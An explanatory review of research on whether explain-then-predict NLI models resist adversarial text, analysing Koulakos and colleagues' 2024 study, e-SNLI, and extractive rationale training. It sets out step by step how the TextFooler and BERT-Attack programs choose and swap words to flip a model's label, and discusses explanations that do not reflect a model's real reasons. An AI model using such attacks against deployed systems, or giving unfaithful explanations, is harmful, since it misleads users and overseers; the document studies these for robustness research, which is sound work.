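# Do the quality and faithfulness of explanations determine how robust explain-then-predict models are?

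## What explain-then-predict models are, and what robustness, quality and faithfulness mean

An explain-then-predict model is a machine-learning system that first produces an explanation of its input and then uses that explanation to help choose a label. A label is one of a fixed set of answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. An ordinary classifier goes straight from the text to the label, without showing users what happened in between. Researchers added the explanation mainly to give people something to inspect, but they also hoped that a model that has to produce a reason before it answers might be harder to mislead with altered or misleading text. Researchers disagree about how far this is true, and in particular about whether the explanations have to be good for the model to become more robust.

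### Natural language inference and the e-SNLI dataset

Much of this research uses one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". If the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", the right label is entailment for the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", neutral for "The man owns the truck" and contradiction for "The man is asleep in bed".

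The truck pair comes from e-SNLI, a dataset that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built on the older Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has roughly 570,000 pairs. The SNLI premises are image captions. *NILE* (2020), a paper on another explaining model, reports that crowdworkers received a caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Camburu and colleagues then paid crowdworkers to explain why each label was right. A worker first highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote a sentence using them. For the truck pair, the sentence was "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." Each training pair received one explanation, and each validation or test pair received three.

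These explanations contain errors, which matters because models learn from them. The researchers searched the collection for empty templates, such as a bare statement that the premise implies the hypothesis, and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. They then graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and still found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was 19.55% for entailment pairs, partly because workers tended to give one reason where several were necessary.

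Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that make sense on their own. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", which is hard to follow without the original sentences. As a result, a reader can usually tell from an e-SNLI explanation alone which label it supports, so it is feasible to build a model that discards the premise and hypothesis once it has an explanation.

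Later authors credit the same paper with the idea that explaining first makes a model more robust. Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) attacked such a model with word substitutions in *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, and wrote that the earlier paper "hints" at this idea. The earlier paper's own claim is more guarded. It starts from the observation that models trained only for accuracy often pick up shallow statistics of their input and turn out brittle. One classifier meant to separate Christian from atheist documents relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". In SNLI, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses. A feature like these, which goes with a label in the training data without being a reason for it, is called a spurious cue.

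Camburu and colleagues then argued that cues help a model much less with explanations than with labels. They found that a model given only the hypothesis, which has little but cues to work with, had far more difficulty writing a correct explanation than guessing the correct label. So they reasoned that when a model that explains first also gets the label right, one can have more trust that it did so "for the right reasons". A thesis chapter that grew out of this work, in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the aim as steering neural models away from spurious correlations. The 2018 paper did not test any attack.

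Its argument also has a gap. Cues are seldom enough to produce a *correct* explanation, but the model can still answer after writing an incorrect one. It could react to the word "nobody" by writing a false explanation in the form typical of contradictions ("X is not Y"), then predict the right label from that form alone.

### Four designs

How much an explanation could protect a model depends on how the explanation is connected to the label, and papers use overlapping names for quite different ways of connecting the two.

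A two-stage pipeline uses two separate networks. The explainer, *E*, receives the premise and hypothesis as its input, *x*, and writes a free-text explanation, meaning one in new sentences. The predictor, *C*, receives only that explanation and chooses the label, *C*(*E*(*x*)). If an attacker changes *x* to *x′* but the explainer still writes the same explanation, so that *E*(*x′*) = *E*(*x*), the label cannot change. This is the only reason the pipeline's structure gives to expect robustness, but a small change to the input may well produce a different explanation.

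The drawback of this shielding is that the predictor has to work without the input. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". For the premise "A woman is in the park", that sentence explains equally well why "A person is in the park" follows and why "There is no person in the park" is false. A predictor that receives only the explanation cannot tell which label is meant. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use the term "sufficiency assumption" for the idea that the explanation alone is enough to predict the label. They argue that it suits tasks where part of the text contains the answer better than tasks that need background knowledge. They also discuss an older objection, that it is odd to explain a label before choosing one. An explainer that writes "implies" rather than "does not mean" has in effect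 already chosen the label, so the predictor only decodes that choice, along with any cue that influenced it.

A single network can also generate the explanation and then the label. It predicts the label from both the input and its own explanation, so the label is a function *f*(*x*, *E*(*x*)). Such a model can still use information that the explanation leaves out, but a changed word in the input can also change the label without changing the explanation. Language models that reason step by step before they answer have this form. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) describes "chain-of-thought" as the later name for explain-then-predict.

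Label-first models output the label before the explanation, so the written explanation cannot influence that label. They are not strictly explain-then-predict models, but the term is sometimes used for them too. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) lists "explain-then-predict" among the existing names for the class of models it studies, although its own models write the explanation after the label. Learning to write explanations may still affect a label-first model's predictions, because the training changes the network's weights. If the model becomes more robust, the improvement comes from that training rather than from the explanation it writes after each label. Label-first models are therefore a useful comparison for testing whether the written explanation itself helps.

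The last design uses extractive rationales, in which the explainer selects words or sentences from the input and the predictor receives only the selection. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) required the selected words to be few, interpretable and sufficient for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022), the explainer produces a mask of zeros and ones over the input, and the parts marked zero are removed before the predictor runs. The structure is the same as the two-stage pipeline, although researchers often train both parts together. But the explainer can only delete text, so it cannot add information that the input lacks. For example, the fact that leaning over a truck involves touching it is in neither of the two truck sentences, so no selection from them can include it.

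| Design | What the label can depend on | Can a changed input alter the label while the explanation stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage pipeline | The written explanation | No |
| Single model, explanation then label | The input and the explanation | Yes |
| Label-first model | The input | Yes |
| Extractive selection | The selected words | No |

### Three kinds of robustness

A model is robust to a change in its inputs if it still correctly labels the inputs it labeled correctly before the change. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, found that separate lines of research define robustness differently, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the change. Three kinds of change matter for explain-then-predict models.

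Word substitution replaces words with near-synonyms to try to change the model's predicted label. In an example from Koulakos and colleagues, "A couple walks hand in hand" becomes "A pair walks hand in hand", which should still entail that a couple is walking together.

Distracting text is irrelevant text added to an input without changing the original words. For example, Chen and colleagues add "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review, which a model should still classify as favourable.

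Robustness to spurious cues, or to changed data more broadly, shows on examples where a cue appears without its usual label. In SNLI, "sleeping" mostly goes with contradiction, but "The baby is sleeping" follows from "The baby is napping in a crib". Some test sets of this kind contain pairs in which a person has edited a few words so that the correct label changes. A good model has to change its prediction after such an edit, which is the opposite of what a synonym attack requires.

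A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, if a model ignores the premise and answers from cues in the hypothesis, substitutions in the premise never change its answers, so it is perfectly robust by that measure. But it fails when the cues no longer correlate with the labels.

The design of a model can have the same one-sided effect. A selecting model can leave out the sentence about the tea, but it has to keep "pair" if the answer depends on who is walking. Chen and colleagues tested only added text for a related reason. They noted that when a human edit changes the right answer, the explainer might find the edited words but the predictor might still be too weak to reason about them.

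Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, give a theoretical analysis of a simple classifier with one reliable feature and one spurious one. They fit a classifier to clean data, shift each training example slightly in the direction that most hurts that classifier, and fit a second classifier to the shifted data. When the spurious feature is the easier one to separate, the second classifier can rely on it more than the first did. Training against small perturbations then makes the model worse on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. When the data are only moderately biased, however, one type of perturbation reduces this reliance. The analysis shows that robustness to small perturbations and robustness to distribution shift can conflict, but it covers only numerical features in synthetic data, so it does not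 show how often they conflict for sentences.

They can also go together. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that a model that relies on spurious cues may be more vulnerable to attacks that exploit those cues, in which case one remedy would address both problems. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, concluded that some test sets from outside the training domain give no insight into robustness, and that current adversarial evaluations are too easy to thwart to test it thoroughly. A gain under synonym attacks is therefore evidence only of robustness to those attacks, and any broader claim requires other tests.

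### Quality, plausibility and faithfulness

Explanation quality is how correct, relevant and well written an explanation is. People can grade it, or automatic scores can compare the explanation with ones that people wrote. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of two narrower terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whatever the model actually did. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what made the model choose its label. Some authors use "quality" as an umbrella term. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), for example, uses it to cover plausibility, faithfulness and utility, which is whether the explanation helps a user reach a goal.

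An invented example shows how an explanation's quality can differ from its faithfulness. The premise is "A woman plays the violin on the stage" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is on the stage". Two label-first models both correctly answer "contradiction". Model A chooses this label because the hypothesis contains "nobody", and then writes: "A woman who is playing on the stage is on the stage, so the stage cannot be empty." Model B chooses it by comparing the two sentences, and then writes: "woman there she play, so is somebody, not nobody." Readers would prefer model A's explanation because it is fluent and correct, but it is unfaithful because the model did not use the violinist to choose the label. Model B's explanation is clumsy but faithful, because the model did compare the two sentences.

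If the premise changes to "The stage is empty", Model B switches to entailment. Model A still answers "contradiction" because "nobody" is still there, and readers could not have predicted this from its polished explanation.

Faithfulness does not make a model robust either. If model A had written "The word 'nobody' means contradiction", its explanation would have been faithful and the model just as fragile, though a reader would have known about the weakness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly points out that a language model can make a wrong prediction and still faithfully explain the reasoning that led to it.

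Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because a reader cannot tell models A and B apart from what they wrote. People who grade explanations are measuring plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude correct labels, because it must be possible to explain a mistaken prediction faithfully. Tests of faithfulness instead tend to change something in the input or the model and compare the effect with what the explanation implies. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will misdescribe the model somewhere.

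Some researchers use "faithfulness" in other senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the model's reasoning with faithfulness to the input, which is whether the output fits the text the user supplied. Koulakos and colleagues graded by hand whether each explanation expresses the correct label for its pair. They call this "semantic faithfulness", but by the definitions above it is a measure of quality.

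The two-stage pipeline does not fully escape the problem. Its predictor receives only the explanation, so the label must come from the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues use the common phrase "faithful by construction" for this design, with caveats. But the predictor may still have responded to the explanation's form rather than its content, and the explainer may have written it because of "nobody" rather than the violinist. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reports the same problem with extractive models, whose two parts do not always behave as people would expect from the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg regard any claim that a design is inherently interpretable as unproven until someone has tested it.

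Koulakos and colleagues' 2024 paper draws two conclusions that seem to conflict. It first concludes that even lower-quality explanations are sufficient to make NLI models more robust, and that guaranteeing robustness does not require evaluating the explanations' quality or faithfulness. Elsewhere it concludes that better explanations bring more robustness, and that effort should go into making explanations more faithful and linguistically correct. The paper therefore leaves unclear whether poor explanations still help, and whether someone must check that explanations are faithful before claiming that a model is robust.

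## Word-substitution attacks on a two-stage pipeline

In a study presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024, Koulakos and colleagues tested whether explaining before predicting protects a model from attacks. They built four two-stage pipelines for natural language inference and ran the same word-substitution attacks on all four and on an ordinary classifier.

### The pipelines and the baseline

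Each explainer joins two pretrained language models. An encoder turns the premise and hypothesis into numerical vectors, and a decoder turns those vectors into an explanation, one word at a time. The decoder is the small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The encoder is one of four models. BERT, from 2018, has 110 million parameters. RoBERTa, with 125 million, is BERT with an improved pretraining procedure. DistilBERT (66 million) and ALBERT (12 million) are smaller variants of BERT. Each pipeline is named below after its encoder, since only the encoder changes.

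Koulakos and colleagues trained every explainer on e-SNLI to generate an explanation from a sentence pair. They trained the predictor, a separate BERT classifier, on the dataset's human-written explanations. The two are combined only when the finished pipeline runs, so during training the explainer gets no feedback on whether its explanations lead to the right label, and the predictor receives no machine-written explanations. For the premise "A Land Rover is being driven across a river" and the hypothesis "A vehicle is crossing a river", the explainer writes "Land Rover is a vehicle", and the predictor has to choose entailment from that explanation alone.

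The baseline is BERT trained directly on premises and hypotheses, without explanations. Before any attack, it labels 90.13% of the test pairs correctly, while the pipelines range from 85.15% for DistilBERT to 87.97% for RoBERTa. The predictor reaches 97.47% when it receives explanations that people wrote, so most of the pipelines' mistakes must start with the explainer. The pipelines are least accurate on neutral pairs, labeling 80% to 82% of them correctly, compared with at least 85.8% for entailment and contradiction.

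The researchers themselves graded each explainer's output on a sample of 100 pairs, and accepted an explanation only if it gave every reason for the label. In one pair, the premise describes an elderly woman picking out vegetables and the hypothesis describes a young girl blowing bubbles. They rejected "An elderly woman is not a young girl" because it did not add that picking out vegetables is different from blowing bubbles. By this standard, 77.17% of the RoBERTa explainer's sentences were correct, 76.14% of BERT's, 73.33% of ALBERT's and 72.53% of DistilBERT's. The rejected explanation would probably still have led the predictor to "contradiction", which helps to explain why all four pipelines label more pairs correctly than they explain correctly.

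### How the two attacks choose their words

The researchers used two existing attack programs, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Both treat the model as a black box, meaning they cannot inspect the network but can submit altered texts and receive a label and a confidence score for each. They first find the words that most affect the model's answer, then try replacements until the label changes.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler. It works as follows.

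1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall, and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the highest-ranked word, look up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors designed to put synonyms close together. Discard any whose similarity to the original word is below a threshold, δ, which the researchers set at 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1.
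3. Keep only words with the same part of speech. Insert each into the sentence, and use a separate model to check that the new sentence is still close enough in meaning to the old one.
4. Submit the surviving versions to the target model. If any of them changes the label, return the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, keep the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and go on to the next word in the ranking.

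Much of the attack's effect comes from the word ranking. Jin and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%, with about 60 queries per example. When they picked the words at random and kept everything else the same, accuracy fell only to 59.2%.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacement words from BERT. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then gives the whole original sentence to a pretrained BERT and takes the *K* most probable words at each position as candidates. The word under attack stays visible during this step because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog".

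This method produces words that fit the context and needs only 16 queries per SNLI hypothesis. But these words may not be synonyms of the ones they replace. Li and colleagues note that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so they filter out antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers. They describe no such filter for natural language inference.

To attack a pipeline, TextFooler and BERT-Attack each alter the premise or the hypothesis, submit the pair to the explainer, and receive only the predictor's label and confidence. Koulakos and colleagues attacked the premise and the hypothesis separately. They ran TextFooler with δ set to 0.7 and 0.75 (the higher value allows only closer synonyms) and BERT-Attack with *K* set to 6 and 8 (the higher value provides more words to try).

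### What the attacks did

Two measures describe the damage. Take the BERT pipeline when TextFooler attacks the premise with δ at 0.7. It labels 86.72% of all test pairs correctly before the attack and 27.76% after it, and this second figure is the after-attack accuracy. The attack has overturned the difference, 58.96% of all pairs. But the program only attacks pairs that the model labels correctly to begin with, so the attack success rate is a share of those:

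(86.72 − 27.76) / 86.72 = 67.99%

The table gives the main results for TextFooler with δ at 0.7 and BERT-Attack with *K* at 6. Each cell shows the accuracy after the attack, followed by the attack success rate in brackets, both in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | TextFooler on premise | TextFooler on hypothesis | BERT-Attack on premise | BERT-Attack on hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
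| Baseline (no explanation) | 90.13 | 24.93 (72.16) | 10.33 (88.46) | 19.26 (78.50) | 9.16 (89.77) |
| RoBERTa pipeline | 87.97 | 28.74 (67.33) | 16.31 (81.46) | 25.40 (71.13) | 16.11 (81.68) |
| BERT pipeline | 86.72 | 27.76 (67.99) | 13.86 (84.01) | 25.18 (70.96) | 15.23 (82.44) |
| ALBERT pipeline | 85.45 | 24.20 (71.69) | 12.68 (85.16) | 21.92 (74.35) | 13.48 (84.23) |
| DistilBERT pipeline | 85.15 | 24.08 (71.10) | 11.83 (86.11) | 23.37 (72.55) | 13.16 (84.54) |

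Every pipeline beats the baseline on both measures under BERT-Attack, and the gap widens when the attack can try more words. With *K* at 8, BERT-Attack on the premise leaves the baseline at 14.79% and the pipelines between 19.02% and 22.54%.

The results for TextFooler are less clear. When it attacks the premise, the ALBERT and DistilBERT pipelines have slightly lower attack success rates than the baseline, which suggests they are more robust, but they also have lower after-attack accuracy, which suggests the opposite. The two measures conflict because these pipelines are less accurate than the baseline before the attack. Out of 10,000 pairs, the baseline would label 9,013 correctly before the attack and 2,493 after it, while the ALBERT pipeline would go from 8,545 to 2,420. The ALBERT pipeline loses a smaller share of its correct answers but still ends up with 73 fewer than the baseline.

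After-attack accuracy is the better guide for choosing between two models because it measures how many answers are still correct. The attack success rate can make a weaker model look better than it is. If a model gets the most fragile pairs wrong before the attack, those pairs are left out of the calculation, and the rate falls even though no pair has become harder to attack.

At the stricter similarity threshold of 0.75, the same two pipelines look even worse. When the premise is attacked, their accuracy drops to 30.92% (ALBERT) and 31.10% (DistilBERT), against 33.22% for the baseline. The paper reports attack success rates of 61.5% and 61.2% for them, lower than the baseline's 62.9%, but these rates don't match its own accuracies. For ALBERT, (85.45 − 30.92) / 85.45 is 63.8%, and the same calculation for DistilBERT gives 63.5%. If the accuracies are right, both pipelines did worse than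 the baseline on both measures. Koulakos and colleagues acknowledge that a poor explainer can make a pipeline less robust than a model with no explanations.

Even the least successful attack on a pipeline overturned 58.88% of its correct answers. This was TextFooler's attack on the premise at the stricter threshold, against the RoBERTa pipeline.

The pipelines are also less accurate than the baseline on clean inputs. The RoBERTa pipeline scores 2.16 points lower on these, but 3.81 points higher when TextFooler attacks the premise at the looser threshold. On a mixture of clean and altered inputs, it would beat the baseline only if more than about 36% were altered. For BERT-Attack on the hypothesis, the figure is about 24%. Few applications are likely to face attacks on that scale, although a system that filters deliberate abuse might.

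### How a changed word reaches the label

An attack on a pipeline can succeed only by changing the explanation, and Koulakos and colleagues give several examples of successful attacks. In one, the premise is "An old man with a package poses in front of an advertisement" and the hypothesis is "A man poses in front of an ad". The explainer generated "An advertisement is an ad", and the predictor predicted entailment. TextFooler then changed "man" to "fella" and "advertisement" to "ad" in the premise. The new explanation was "An old fella is not a man", and the predicted label changed to contradiction.

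The predictor made no mistake here, since "contradiction" is the natural label for that sentence. The error came from the explainer, which did not treat "fella" as a synonym for "man". Ordinary classifiers fail on unusual synonyms in the same way, and adding a written explanation makes the failure visible but does not prevent it.

With the same premise, the correct label for the hypothesis "A man walks by an ad" is contradiction, and the pipeline at first explained that "Poses and walks are not the same". When TextFooler replaced "walks" with "strolls", the explainer wrote that "strolls" is another way to say "poses", and the label changed to entailment. BERT-Attack had the same effect with "steps". So the explainer distinguished "poses" from "walks" but not from these two similar words.

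In both cases the explanation also changed its grammatical form. The researchers observe that "X is Y" explanations mostly lead to entailment, "X is not Y" to contradiction and "X is not necessarily Y" to neutral. An attacker therefore only has to make the explainer switch from one of these forms to another. The researchers point out that in a fully robust pipeline, small changes that preserve meaning would not affect the form.

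The two-stage design is meant to shield predictions from word substitutions, and the pipeline does sometimes keep the correct label where the baseline fails. In the example of the couple walking hand in hand, replacing "couple" with "pair" changed the baseline's prediction to "neutral", while the pipeline's label stayed correct. Before the change, the pipeline's explanation was "If they are walking hand in hand, they are walking together", which relies on a phrase that the substitution did not alter.

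The protection is inconsistent, however. One premise describes a young family that "enjoys feeling ocean waves lap at their feet", and the hypothesis places the family at the beach. In the paper, changing "family" to "familia" misled the baseline but not a pipeline. The paper also lists the same pair among its failure cases. In that case, BERT-Attack changed "ocean waves" to "the waves", the explainer generated an explanation that the family was "not necessarily at the beach", and the predictor predicted "neutral".

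#### Why attacks on the hypothesis work better

In every setting, attacks on the hypothesis did more damage than attacks on the premise. Koulakos and colleagues think this is because the hypothesis is shorter. A premise usually contains details that aren't in the hypothesis, so changing a word there may not affect the answer. A hypothesis consists mostly of claims that the model has to check against the premise, so changing one word may keep the model from finding a match. The "hand in hand" example fits this explanation, because the premise still contained a phrase that was enough to support the hypothesis.

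The same pattern appears in classifiers that do not use explanations. Li and colleagues found that TextFooler reduced the accuracy of ordinary BERT classifiers on SNLI to 4.0% when it attacked the hypothesis and 20.8% when it attacked the premise. BERT-Attack reduced it to 7.4% and 16.1%, respectively. Length may be one cause, since hypotheses averaged 8 words and premises 18. Another may be that classifiers rely on cues in the hypothesis, which attacks on the premise leave unchanged. The attack results alone cannot show how much each cause contributes.

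#### Substitutions that change the right answer

Some of the printed failures are hard to blame on the model. One attack replaced "ocean" with "the", which is not a synonym. People can also feel waves at their feet on the shore of a lake, so "neutral" is a defensible answer to the altered premise. BERT-Attack replaced "rug" with "mat" in a description of two children, and the pipeline's label for the claim that they were on a rug changed from entailment to contradiction. Contradiction is too strong, but a careful reader might also hesitate to say that a mat is a rug. In a sentence about a choir, TextFooler replaced "a church" with "a clerical", which is not a place.

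The attacks' developers report this problem. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered SNLI texts, and the two labels agreed 85% of the time in a sample of 100. In one of their examples, "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running". The premise mentions only a kid, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral. Li and colleagues ran a similar check on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied kinds of text. People labelled 90% of the original pairs correctly but only 70% of the altered ones. The researchers attribute the drop to the many words that premise and hypothesis share, since changing one copy of a shared word makes the pair harder to judge.

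For text classification the problem looks much worse. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) recalculated success rates after asking people whether each altered text kept its original meaning. TextFooler's rate fell from 98.8% to 17.8%. In one invalid example, an attack changes "best" to "worst" in a film review and counts the classifier's negative label as an error. The lower rate does not carry over directly to natural language inference, where Jin and colleagues found much better agreement, but it suggests caution about differences of a few points.

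If a word substitution changes the right answer, a model that keeps its old label is wrong, yet the scoring counts it as robust. A pipeline could benefit from this because its explanation may leave out the detail that changed. The gains in this study range from under 2 to about 8 points, and Koulakos and colleagues do not report asking people to check the altered pairs. Some of the gain might therefore come from pipelines keeping labels that should have changed. The scoring could also understate the gain, if the explainers responded to real changes in meaning more often than the baseline did.

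### Testing the two conclusions

The paper draws its two conclusions from different attacks. Koulakos and colleagues base the case for better explanations on TextFooler, under which RoBERTa did best and two pipelines had lower after-attack accuracy than the baseline. They add that explaining first "is not sufficient on its own". They also claim that lower-quality explanations are enough, and that guaranteeing robustness requires no evaluation of them. They base this claim on BERT-Attack, under which all four pipelines beat the baseline.

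Part of this conflict is only apparent, since imperfect explanations could bring some robustness and better ones could bring more. The advice about evaluation is harder to reconcile. If a weak explainer can make a pipeline less robust than having no explanation, developers have good reason to check how good their explainer is.

#### Are low-quality explanations enough?

Against BERT-Attack, the pipelines with the weakest explainers beat the baseline by a useful margin. With *K* at 6, the DistilBERT pipeline kept 4.11 points more accuracy than the baseline under attacks on the premise and 4.00 points more under attacks on the hypothesis. Even DistilBERT also had a small advantage when TextFooler attacked the hypothesis. The claim fails for TextFooler on the premise, as the paper's other conclusion recognises. Whether these explanations were good enough therefore depended on the attack, and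 a developer could not have predicted the TextFooler failure from the BERT-Attack results.

Even the worst of the four explainers gave a full and correct justification for 72.5% of the graded pairs, under a standard that rejected true but incomplete answers. All four used capable pretrained models and learned from the same human explanations. The study therefore shows that somewhat imperfect explanations can accompany a gain in robustness. It cannot show how bad explanations can get before the gain disappears, because none of its explainers was usually wrong.

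The word "guaranteeing" goes well beyond the evidence, since most attacks on every pipeline succeeded. It would be reasonable to claim only that a developer can find out how a pipeline responds to BERT-Attack by running the attack and counting the correct labels, without reading any explanations.

#### Do better explanations bring more robustness?

The evidence for this is that the models rank in the same order by share of correct explanations and by after-attack accuracy under several attacks. That order is RoBERTa, BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT. It holds when TextFooler attacks the hypothesis at either threshold, when TextFooler attacks the premise at the looser threshold, and when BERT-Attack with *K* = 6 attacks the hypothesis.

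The order does not hold in other settings. When BERT-Attack targets the premise, DistilBERT does better than ALBERT on both measures, although the graders found slightly fewer of its explanations correct. When *K* is 8, the BERT pipeline is also more accurate than RoBERTa (22.54% against 22.22%). These differences are small, and the paper reports only one figure for each model, so readers cannot tell how much they would change if the researchers retrained the models.

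Four explainers are very few for a claim about a trend, since four items will fall into any given order by chance one time in 24. The repeated agreement across settings adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same four models appear each time. The quality scores are also uncertain. The published percentages match 71 correct explanations out of 92, 67 out of 88, 66 out of 90 and 66 out of 91, so each count apparently leaves out a few of the 100 pairs. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 9 points in either direction, roughly twice the gap between the best explainer and the worst, so the real order might be different.

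A larger problem is that the encoder changes along with the quality of the explanations. RoBERTa has ten times as many parameters as ALBERT and was pretrained differently from BERT. It may simply recognise more synonyms, which would improve both its explanations and its resistance to synonym attacks without the first causing the second. The models rank in the same order on accuracy before the attack as on explanation quality, as one would expect if a generally stronger encoder improved accuracy, explanations and robustness together. Jin and colleagues had already noticed that, among classifiers that write no explanations, those with higher original accuracy are usually harder to attack.

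The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. Koulakos and colleagues compare all four pipelines with a BERT classifier, but they do not attack a RoBERTa, ALBERT or DistilBERT classifier that works without explanations. When the RoBERTa pipeline beats the BERT baseline, part of the gain may come from RoBERTa itself. When the ALBERT pipeline falls below that baseline, it might still do better than ALBERT alone.

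#### What the BERT pipeline adds

The fairest comparison is between the BERT pipeline and the BERT baseline, since both process the sentence pair with the same encoder. The pipeline does better on both measures under both attacks. Its after-attack accuracy is 2 to 4 points higher under TextFooler and about 6 to 8 points higher under BERT-Attack. This is the best evidence in the study that something about the two-stage design helps, and it does not depend on the ranking of explainers.

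The comparison does not show what causes the difference in robustness between the pipeline and the baseline. The pipeline consists of three pretrained models with about 344 million parameters in total, while the baseline is a single model with 110 million. The pipeline was also trained on several hundred thousand human explanations that the baseline never received. Testing a control system of similar size whose middle stage wrote something other than an explanation, such as a paraphrase of the two sentences, would help separate these influences.

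The pipeline may also be harder for these programs to search. Both rank words by small falls in the model's confidence. An ordinary classifier's confidence shifts a little with almost any change to its input. The explainers here always choose the most probable next word, so a small change to the input often produces the same explanation. The predictor's confidence then does not change, and the query does not help rank the words. TextFooler lost most of its effectiveness against BERT when it had to pick words at random, so a pipeline that hides which words matter could gain some protection even if its explanations were poor. That would be consistent with the conclusion that low-quality explanations are enough, but the study did not test it. Query counts are only weak evidence that the pipeline is harder to search. TextFooler needed 44.1 queries per premise against the BERT pipeline and 43.74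 against the baseline. The difference was larger for BERT-Attack, which needed 29.77 and 26.96.

None of these findings bear on faithfulness in the strict sense, because the grading measured only quality. The recommendation to make explanations more faithful may be sensible, but it does not follow from the attack results.

### Later work

A better test would use the same encoder throughout, vary only the quality of the explanations, and compare each pipeline with a baseline. No such test of these pipelines, and no replication of the original study, appears to have come out by December 2026. Related work has studied other questions.

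*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) applies BERT-Attack to models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. The attack replaces words in the question to expose cases where a model relies on spurious cues, tying particular words to particular answers and explanations. It is meant to reveal weaknesses in models that explain their answers, not to test whether explaining makes them more robust.

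*ExplainableGuard* (2025) uses explanations to defend against attacks. A language model analyses a suspicious text, identifies apparent tampering, such as a misspelling or an odd synonym, and produces a cleaned version with an explanation of the changes. This explanation is about the attack, whereas Koulakos and colleagues' explainers justify a label and do not detect tampering. Changing "fella" back to "man" first would have made the explainer's task much easier.

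Attack programs have since improved. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) describes one that learns its strategy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It reduces BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 2.03% with 13 queries per example, and it changes about 5% of the words, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler. Its altered texts are also more similar to the originals on an automatic measure, scoring 0.65 against 0.45. An attack like this would give a cleaner test of the pipelines than the two that Koulakos and colleagues used, because fewer of its successes should come from changes in meaning.

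## Models that select part of the input before predicting

A word-substitution attack succeeds when the explainer fails to recognise a synonym. Distracting text looks easier to handle, because the model only has to omit it, and omitting text is all an extractive model's explainer does.

### The mask and the training loss

Suppose the input *x* has *L* parts, which can be single words or whole sentences. The explainer *E* outputs a mask *z*, a list of *L* zeros and ones, and the predictor *C* receives only the parts marked with a one:

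*z* = *E*(*x*), label = *C*(*z* ⊙ *x*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying part by part, so a part multiplied by zero disappears. If the explainer assigns zero to an added sentence, such as "The tea looks horrible", the predictor never receives it. But Chen and colleagues point out that the inserted sentence still shifts the position of the original text, which could confuse the predictor.

Most datasets provide labels but no rationales, so the explainer has to learn what to select from the labels alone. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derived a training loss for this from a principle called the information bottleneck. The selected text *Z* should contain as little information as possible about the input *X* and as much as possible about the label *Y*, which means minimising

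β · *I*(*X*; *Z*) − *I*(*Z*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and β sets how strongly to favour short selections. These quantities are hard to compute for text, so the researchers minimise an upper bound, leaving out constants:

loss = E[−log *q*(*y* | *z* ⊙ *x*)] + β · Σ KL[*p*(*z*ⱼ | *x*) ‖ *r*(*z*ⱼ)]

The first term is the predictor's ordinary error, averaged over masks that the explainer samples. The second is a penalty on each part *j* of the input. The explainer gives each part a probability θ of being kept, and the penalty grows as θ moves away from a preset rate π:

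θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

If π is 0.1, the penalty is zero at θ = 0.1, about 0.11 when the explainer is certain to drop the part, and about 2.30 when it is certain to keep it. The penalty for keeping a sentence is roughly twenty times the penalty for dropping it, so keeping it is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the difference. A remark about tea should not help to predict a beer's rating, so the penalty favors dropping it.

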